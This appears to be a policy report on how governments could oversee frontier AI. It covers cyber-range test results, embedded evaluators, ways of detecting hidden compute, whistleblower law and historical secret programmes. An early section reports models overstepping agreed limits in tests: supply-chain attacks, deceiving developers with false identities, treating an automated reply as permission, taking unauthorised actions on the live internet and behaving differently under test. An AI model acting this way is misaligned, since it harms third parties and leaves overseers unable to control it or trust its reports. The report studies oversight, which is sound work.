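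UK AISI spent five months on a new test network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network simulated a company with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started without login details and had to take control of the research systems. Unlike in earlier tests, UK AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

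Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which is cheap compared with hiring a skilled human attacker for 15 hours, let alone 43.

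These results are less dramatic than they look. A set-up error gave the models access from the start to internal systems that should have been out of bounds. UK AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and no security staff were watching. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

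TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister received the findings before a speech on 30 November, the day before they were published. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, and said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. It is unclear whether any minister knew the result by the time the model went on sale.

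### What a model does unasked

UK AISI also gave the pre-release GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers off, to see whether it would attack software outside the agreed limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

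The percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each, but this is a guess because Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task explicitly to the local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack on simulated internet targets, though it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that a human probably hadn't written it.

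A different simulation made Astra look better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that this simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Both results may be accurate, because a model can behave well in ordinary work and badly when it has an opportunity to attack. But an official who had received only one of them would have misjudged the model, and a developer writing a summary could easily choose the more flattering result.

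Testing of this kind can cause harm. In 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the test's 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but a developer asked to hand over a model without safeguards could now reasonably ask how the government would contain the model.

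### Why a test can't show that a model is safe

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes an attack in a test can do at least that much under those conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the time, tools and number of attempts testers gave it. UK AISI made this point about its Zero Energy results and thought they probably understated what the Astra models could do.

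Testers can miss a dangerous ability if they run a model only a few times. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. It will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and testers who see only those failures may report that it cannot do the task. But an attacker who runs it 50 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%.

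Test results also depend on the resources testers give a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare them over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. It allowed 100 million tokens for the simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute also used simple scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. Better scaffolding would probably have raised the scores, and a developer's own staff could use both more tokens and better scaffolding.

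A model can also improve after the test. Some weeks after its first results, UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as before, and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Both versions had the same name, so an official relying on the earlier results would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

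Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its results on Astra's unauthorised attacks.

A test that shows a minimum level of capability doesn't establish a minimum level of danger, because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with security staff on duty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it was very hard to use results to learn much about settings other than the one tested. Officials who want to know whether a model is safe to use inside a company therefore also have to examine the monitoring, the limits on what the model can reach, and the people in charge.

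### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to do the same. The outside auditors promised in the White House Accord do not have to work inside the company.

Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys models. An evaluator with that access would almost certainly notice a model that the company's researchers used every day. It could also learn whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or part of a pattern.

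The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 2 December 2026, Infocom, a Greek technology news site, reported that Anthropic was already working with evaluators who had access inside the company. OpenAI was further behind, saying in October that it was still "actively finalizing contracts", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

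Nobody has settled whom the evaluators report to. Neither company's pledge gives a government the right to see the evaluators' findings, although Amodei has since asked Congress to make embedded evaluators part of federal law. Officials could still learn from published reports, but the companies and evaluators spent the autumn arguing over who controls publication.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve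 whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

Developers have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who has seen how one of them trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. One proposal is to ban evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Another is to have employees watch the evaluators work, which might protect secrets but would make it harder for staff to speak freely.

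Even evaluators with access to a developer's offices will learn less if employees think that talking to them is risky. A dispute at OpenAI raises this concern, whichever side is right. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

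### The inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. It authorised this resident inspector programme in 1977 because inspectors visiting from regional offices saw too little of a plant's daily work. It expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and now normally assigns at least two inspectors to each operating plant.

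Federal rules require the plant's owner to give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of a regular employee. The wording resembles Anthropic's promise, but the owner has no choice. The owner must also provide a free office and open its records, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors watch the control room, attend meetings and follow up on faults. They cannot run the plant, but they report to the NRC, which can fine the owner or order it to shut the reactor down.

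An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to trust them too much, so the NRC normally reassigns its inspectors within seven years. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. Plant owners pay most of the cost of inspections through compulsory fees to the NRC, but they can't choose or dismiss inspectors, or withhold payment because they dislike a report.

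Inspectors stationed permanently at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio did not prevent a serious failure there. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem. Inspectors had known about some warning signs, including acid deposits, but had not realised how serious they were.

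An inspector at an AI company would probably find warning signs even harder to interpret, because a nuclear engineer at least knows what a sound reactor lid looks like. AI development is also harder to observe in person, since it runs on computers that may be in several states or countries, so access to the company's logs and internal messages would help an inspector more than an office on site. The NRC's inspectors also have authority through licensing, because a plant that shut them out could lose its licence to operate. A frontier developer doesn't need a licence.

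### Auditors chosen and paid by the audited

Faculty has almost none of the protections that keep a nuclear inspector independent. Anthropic chose Faculty and will pay it directly. Faculty's owner, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

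None of this shows that Faculty will do poor work, and a large firm may be better able to afford losing a client than a small one. But the auditor Arthur Andersen is a well-known warning from accounting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Public companies still pay for their own audits, but in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years.

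Better evidence comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and re-measured a sample of the results.

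Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It suggests that auditors can become much more honest when the company they audit no longer chooses them and someone else repeats part of their work.

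That would be hard to copy directly in AI. A technician can measure smoke from a chimney a second time, but there is no similarly simple way to check an evaluator's judgement about whether a company monitors its models properly. Regulators in Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, while few organisations can assess a frontier model. Non-profit evaluators have discussed pilots inside Anthropic using their own funds, which removes one source of pressure but limits how much they can do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". A law that requires audits, as Illinois's will, won't make auditors independent if developers can replace those they find too strict.

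## How could a government learn of a programme that nobody reported?

A government could probably spot a large AI data centre without anyone's help, but it would need somebody to tell it what the computers inside were doing. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales show how much computing power exists and often who owns it. Employees know which models a company has, but they take a serious risk by telling officials, and the law protects only some of them.

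### One training run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold, over 100 days. Its computers must perform about 5.8 × 10^19 useful operations a second. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14, roughly what Nvidia's H100 sustains in a long run, the developer needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, the run draws about 200 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which would mean about 190 megawatts for this run.

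That is about a quarter of what the city of San Diego uses on average, so nobody could hide it in an ordinary office block. The biggest AI sites are much larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824.

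The run in the example would use a fifth of the New Carlisle site. It would take 20 days if it used the whole site with the same type of chip. A developer that already has a site like this can train a secret model without building anything new. A developer with fewer chips can take longer, since a 200-day run needs half the chips and half the electricity.

### What is visible from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site they had already found in Indiana.

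They can also estimate a site's power from its cooling. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch's model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. That is roughly enough cooling for the run in the example.

Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a site as large as New Carlisle, an error of that factor would exceed the 200 megawatts used by the entire run.

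Smaller sites are harder to recognise, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Power | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

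A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that. If the developer in the example divided its chips among 21 sites, each would be just under 10 megawatts. Training one model across many sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the "growing success" of this kind of training as a challenge for inspectors.

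These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a deliberately concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Power, chip and cloud records

An American developer leaves records before it switches anything on, because it needs a connection to the grid and normally an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. Gas turbines need a permit too, so an American company would still appear in the records if it generated its own power. A state could be better at hiding its power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, about enough for the run in the example.

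In electricity records, a data centre appears as a large load that barely changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines look much the same, and the United States has identified 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Officials could still investigate each large load individually, but this gets harder as smaller sites are included. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

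Chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million can be traced too, leaving about a million. That is nearly seven times what the example needs, but those chips are presumably spread among many owners.

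A sales record names the buyer, but if the buyer rents the chips to someone else, officials need the cloud company's customer records to learn who is using them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those whose purchases could let them train a large AI model with potentially dangerous uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Those reports would not have covered American developers renting from American cloud companies, which was a large omission for detecting undisclosed domestic models.

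### What the chips are doing

Even with all these records, officials would not know which model a company was training, how capable it was, or whether the chips were training a model or doing something else, such as answering customers' questions. Epoch says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are often secret. One site can also run many jobs at once.

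Detailed electricity data might distinguish training a model from serving customers. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that when tens of thousands of chips paused or restarted together during training, the data centre's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts. A utility could notice these swings, but developers can smooth them out. Some newer training methods also have a model generate huge numbers of answers, which probably looks more like ordinary customer use.

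Power records also would not show when staff began to use the finished model, because an internal model can run on a small share of the chips that trained it, alongside the company's public products. Physical evidence is therefore least useful for the companies most likely to have an undisclosed model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are already known to have enormous data centres. It is more useful for a company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, because a large purchase of chips may be the first sign of what it is building.

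### The same ability with less computing power

Compute thresholds and satellite searches become less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, though the true rate is uncertain. After two years, training a model as capable as the one in the example would take about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the thresholds in California and New York.

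Chips' performance per watt also rises about 1.6-fold each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. Over two years, the two trends together would cut the power needed for the run from 200 megawatts to about 9, just below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres.

The newest models will probably still need huge sites, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models. But a state that wanted to detect every model able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack would have to look for smaller buildings, among more possible owners, as efficiency improved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computing power is likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail. They expect tracking new chips from the factory to hold up better, because production is concentrated in so few companies.

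### Foreign programmes

Satellites matter more abroad, where officials can't demand permits or send inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Condensed vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and coloured smears in the satellite images where fans were turning led Epoch to judge that buildings were operating.

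The run in the example would take about six months if every chip there worked on it at the same efficiency. The images don't show whether Huawei or anyone else has tried this.

Chinese developers can also rent American chips remotely, because US export controls cover the sale of a chip but not access to it through the cloud. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, estimates that this could increase China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department regulate such access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power without customer records, and offers only the hope that Washington keeps a good secret estimate.

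Published intelligence assessments contain little about particular models. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 concluded that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. A minister could not have learned from either assessment what a Chinese laboratory was about to release. Classified reports may be better, though the surprise over DeepSeek in early 2025 suggests that they were not good enough then.

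### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

People involved in a secret programme can reveal information that satellite images can't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, any of whom might talk. Researchers are the most important sources on an undisclosed model, because a cooling technician knows little beyond what satellite images show.

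In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms and said that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

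In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

The following month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing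 staff waive such rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The complaint's clearest effect was in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received it, wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements in August 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill.

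### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 is the first American law to protect employees who warn about catastrophic AI risk, but it covers few of them. As Kwon and Casper note, it protects staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher is covered, but an engineer who notices an alarming new model while repairing a server probably isn't. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a crime or a breach of regulations, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

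Large developers in California must also let covered staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on any investigation. New York's RAISE Act has no such provisions, but this matters less because the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

The federal bill would cover far more people. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security failures that might lead to the theft of AI technology, even if nobody had yet been hurt. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) says employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice the pay they lost.

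| | California SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | a breach of the AI Act | a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
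| To whom | the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | the AI Office or national authorities | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| Status | in force since January 2026 | online channel since November 2025, protection for AI Act reports since August 2026 | pending on 5 November 2026 |

Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate did unanimously pass a bill in May 2026 to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). Senators evidently agreed more easily on that bill than on Grassley's, which covers people who report what AI companies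 are doing.

The EU's reporting channel is an encrypted online form run by the AI Office. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and someone in San Francisco could use it. But European employment law would probably not protect that person if a Californian employer found out. The form is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, so its value for a purely internal model depends on whether the act applies to such models, which is unsettled.

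### From a tip to a decision

A whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong, know which office to tell and accept the personal risk. Kwon and Casper doubt that regulators can depend on whistleblowers. Each of these steps is harder when the model is undisclosed.

Having an unreported internal model is usually legal, so an employee may see nothing to report. An engineer who uses the model every day may not have seen the results of its dangerous-capability tests, and the person who ran the tests may not know that managers have left the results out of a summary. A federal law lets employees reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. Better protection for whistleblowers would therefore work best alongside a duty to report internal models, because hiding one would then be a violation.

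It can also be unclear whom to tell. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general and federal authorities, but doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports on internal use, among the protected recipients. CAISI has the expertise to understand a warning about a model but no power to investigate the company.

The risk remains even when the law protects the employee. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a colleague considering a report would have noticed that. Legal remedies also come late. An employee who wins double back pay after two years has spent those years without a salary, in a small industry where other employers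 know about the case.

Officials are much more likely to learn of a model if many people know about it. Suppose each of these people has a 1% chance of informing officials in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one will inform officials that year is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If only 20 know, it is about 18%. The real chances are not independent, because colleagues influence one another. Still, a company that restricts a project to a small team for security reasons also makes disclosure much less likely.

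There seems to be no public case in which officials acted after an employee told them about an undisclosed frontier model. The disclosures of 2024 changed OpenAI's contracts, mainly through the press, and the November 2026 warnings about unreleased models also came through journalists. Officials might have good reason to keep a confidential tip quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist.

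The Theranos case shows what a tip can achieve. The company claimed to have invented a revolutionary blood test and kept the technology secret. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. The agency's inspectors visited that month and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. Cheung's letter worked because the agency could enter the building, understand what it found there and stop the work. No American agency can do all three at a frontier AI developer.

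## Who oversees a secret programme run or classified by the state?

When a state runs a secret programme, or classifies work that a company does for it, only the people the state has chosen to tell can oversee that work. In the best-documented American cases, these people kept the secret well but were poor at spotting mistakes, often because they had too little information or nobody to help them interpret it. Congress has since passed several laws on whom officials must tell, but none clearly covers the government's current secret work on AI.

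### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion. At first, officials paid for it with money that Congress had approved under other headings. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from the budget of the Army's engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production".

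By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could divert. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how a few members of Congress were then told about the bomb. In February, War Secretary Henry Stimson told three House leaders, accompanied by the Army's chief of staff and the government's leading science adviser. Four senators learned of it in June. One got a phone call an hour before the meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

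Those seven made up about 1.3% of the 531 members of Congress. With their help, the War Department got $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson found no sign in the floor debate record that any other member questioned the item. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the leaders told colleagues that such spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning. The secret nearly got out when Speaker Sam Rayburn noticed one of the seven looking guilty beside a reporter, but Rayburn took the reporter aside and persuaded him not to write about it.

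Members who approved the spending knew that a large project existed. In February 1945 Patterson told a House subcommittee that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who inspected military sites for waste at his own expense, was not satisfied, because officials would not let him visit the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson told him and two colleagues that even he, Patterson, did not know the nature of the project. Patterson may have been evading the question, but if he was telling the truth, he supervised one of the project's main funds without knowing what the money was for.

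Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel might have spotted an overpriced road from those figures, but he could not have used them to judge whether the bomb would work or whether the country should build it. He finally visited Oak Ridge in 1945, after Roosevelt's death.

Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war spending, got no further. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the government was building a plant to make plutonium. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a US Energy Department history, explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Stimson ask the senator to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. When the committee later decided to visit Pasco,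 the War Department refused to allow it.

Nobody briefed Truman on the atomic bomb project when he became vice-president in January 1945, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation says he knew no details until Roosevelt died on 12 April. He did have some idea of it, because in July 1943 he had written to a friend that the Pasco plant was for a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* says that an earlier vice-president, Henry Wallace, belonged to the small group that approved the project's plans in December 1941, so Roosevelt evidently didn't decide whom to tell based on the office they held.

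Stimson mentioned the weapon to Truman on the evening Truman became president, and Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on 25 April. Two days before the briefing, Groves had estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States bombed Hiroshima 103 days after the briefing. Truman might have made the same decision with two more years to think about it, but he would have had time to ask for other advice.

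Soviet spies told Stalin about the Manhattan Project well before anyone briefed Truman. The secrecy worked better against Germany and Japan, the enemies at the time.

The British government kept its decision to build an atomic bomb secret from some of its own ministers. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five colleagues made the decision in January 1947, at a meeting that excluded two senior ministers who had objected to the cost. The government told Parliament in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question.

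### A bomber that few people could examine

The A-12 was a planned stealth bomber for the US Navy's aircraft carriers. It was a *special access programme* from its start in 1984, meaning the Pentagon limited who could know about it more tightly than its classification level alone required. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The companies reported their costs to the Navy every month. Every quarter, the Navy passed the reports to the Secretary of Defense's office, which kept them under special access rules.

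Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst, first saw these reports on 26 March 1990. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), he compared them with the records of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two he concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was then reviewing the programme. Staff mentioned the estimate to him on 28 March, when they put it at only "a few hundred million", and again on 5 April, both times as one risk among others. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, accepted the contractors' assurances and did not press the warning. On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the companies would finish within the ceiling. On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six aircraft for $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors announced an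 overrun too large for them to absorb.

The Pentagon cancelled the A-12 in January 1991. By then it had spent about $3 billion of the $6.7 billion Congress had provided, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. The Navy had already told one admiral to retire and censured two other officers, punishments that the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as among the most severe in recent history.

Accounts differ on how much secrecy contributed to this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one of several causes. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate. A Navy inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. In 1989, the Pentagon's budget staff had warned of a $500 million overrun, but senior officials dismissed the warning.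 The C-17 transport aircraft, which was not secret, also overran its contract.

But secrecy probably made the mistake harder to correct. Betti told investigators that he had seen Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new because nobody had let him see the reports earlier. If several analysts had been following the reports since 1988, the estimate would have been harder to dismiss as one newcomer's opinion.

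The rules also gave the contractor some control over its overseers. When Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to hand over their notes for a security review, and the company lost one set. It then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over the work of officials checking on it. AI developers that want to approve evaluators' reports before publication are asking for similar control, though their motive is to protect trade secrets.

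Congress learned even later. On 25 April 1990 it received a detailed report based on a plan to buy 858 aircraft, and the next day Cheney cut the plan to 620. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) found that the next report, dated June, arrived on 29 October. By then both chambers had passed the defence budget and adjourned.

Even the courts could not fully examine the programme. The contractors sued, arguing among other things that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve that claim without exposing state secrets. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

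### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising never to make them, while it was setting up the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of several dozen institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian research. The convention had no inspections. When anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

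The Soviet biological weapons programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because it was illegal under international law, Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). He thinks it very likely that only a few members of the General Staff knew about it in the early years. Biopreparat officials used two cover stories. They told outsiders that an institute did civilian work, and told people with some access that it was developing defences against germ weapons. At one institute with 4,200 staff, about 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though many others must have guessed.

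The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the United States had a secret programme of its own, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this but did not necessarily tell other decision-makers, who therefore had no basis for disputing the claim. Secrecy thus hid the Soviet programme and also kept people from correcting the main argument for it.

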